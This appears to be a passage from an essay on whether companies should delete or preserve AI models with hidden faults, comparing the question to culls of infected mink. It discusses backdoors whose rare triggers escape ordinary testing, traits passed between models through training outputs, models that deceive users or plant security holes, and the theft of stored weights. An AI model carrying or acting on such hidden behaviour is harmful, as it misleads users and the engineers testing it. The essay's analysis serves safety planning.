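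Even if a model has experiences while running, stored weights are not running, so they have none. The model's last conversation ends when the company retires it, and deletion only removes the chance of running it again. A defender of preservation could reply that killing a patient under anaesthetic takes away her future, even though she has no experiences at the time. But the patient is going to wake up, whereas a retired model may never run again. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, calls the promise a good precedent but argues that the case for it as a direct benefit to models is weaker than it first seems.

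It is also unclear how many individuals a lineage contains. If each set of weights counts as one, deleting forty models is a small loss compared with 15.6 million mink. If each conversation counts, there may be many millions, but conversations end anyway when users close them.

On balance, these arguments are a good reason not to delete models casually, since storing them costs so little, but they are too speculative to outweigh a serious and likely danger to people.

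### Infected, exposed and uninvolved models

In the invented company, the coding assistant corresponds to an infected animal. The phone model is exposed because it learned from the coding assistant's outputs. The chat assistant is also exposed if the fault came from the base model or if engineers trained the chat assistant on the coding assistant's text. If the fault came from the March coding data and there was no such training, the chat assistant is uninvolved, like a healthy mink in Denmark's zone 3, and the company would need much better evidence to justify deleting it.

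Governments killed healthy animals partly because some might have had hidden infections. This reason does apply to models, because a backdoor can be very hard to find. Suppose its trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000 and the model responds to it 23.5 per cent of the time, like the students that answered in French. A tester who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

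Engineers still have better options than vets had. They can run the same model millions of times, compare it with earlier checkpoints and examine its weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies hidden traits from the changes fine-tuning made to a student model, without access to the training data. Researchers have not shown that such methods would catch every dangerous fault. But a model out of service causes no new harm while engineers test it, so the company does not face a deadline like the one Danish ministers set for the mink.

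Another reason for killing healthy animals was that each one could host the disease. This hardly applies to models, which acquire a trait only when somebody trains them. The company can protect the chat assistant by keeping the coding assistant's outputs out of its training data. Deleting the chat assistant would prevent only training runs that the company could cancel instead.

The safety case for deleting a line of models, like the case for a cull, depends on future danger rather than guilt. A model that deceives users may seem more to blame than a mink because it can explain why deception is wrong, but its developers chose how to train it.

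### Archives, surviving copies and theft

Storing a line of models would usually reduce the danger almost as much as deleting it. If storage makes the risk acceptable, deletion does more harm than necessary and fails Birch's test of reasonable necessity. This is true even if models have no interests, because researchers may need the faulty model to find out how the fault arose and whether a new model shares it.

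Deletion may also fail to remove the danger. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own hardware, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Users can also strip out the safeguards. If the developer of such a model deletes its own copy, the downloaded copies remain, and the developer can no longer study the fault as easily. A government trying to delete an open-weight lineage would be in a worse position than officials culling badgers, because surviving copies could be anywhere and anyone could make more.

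Closed models can also leave traces elsewhere, because rivals sometimes train models on their outputs without permission. Anthropic claims to have cut this practice by more than 90 per cent, which suggests that some of it continues. Text that a faulty model has produced may also remain in other companies' training data. The experiments on unrelated models suggest that hidden traits would often transfer weakly or not at all in this way, but deleting the original model would not prevent any transfer that did occur.

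The best argument for deletion is that somebody might steal the archive. If the chance of theft were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one theft over twenty years would be about 18 per cent. If the model could help the thieves build a biological weapon, its speculative interests would be a poor reason to accept that risk. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights has no exception for models too dangerous to keep, and it probably should have one.

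The harm a thief could do with an old model is likely to fall as similar models become freely available, so preventing theft matters most in the first few years. During that time a company could store the weights offline, encrypted with a key divided among several people. This would make theft much harder but would also slow research. Deletion would be easier to justify if those precautions were inadequate and the company had good reason to believe that no other copies existed.

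Even then, the developer has to assess the danger of theft for each model separately. Anyone who stole the coding assistant might learn how to plant security holes. If the chat assistant has neither the fault nor any other dangerous ability, sharing a base model with the coding assistant is not a reason to delete it.
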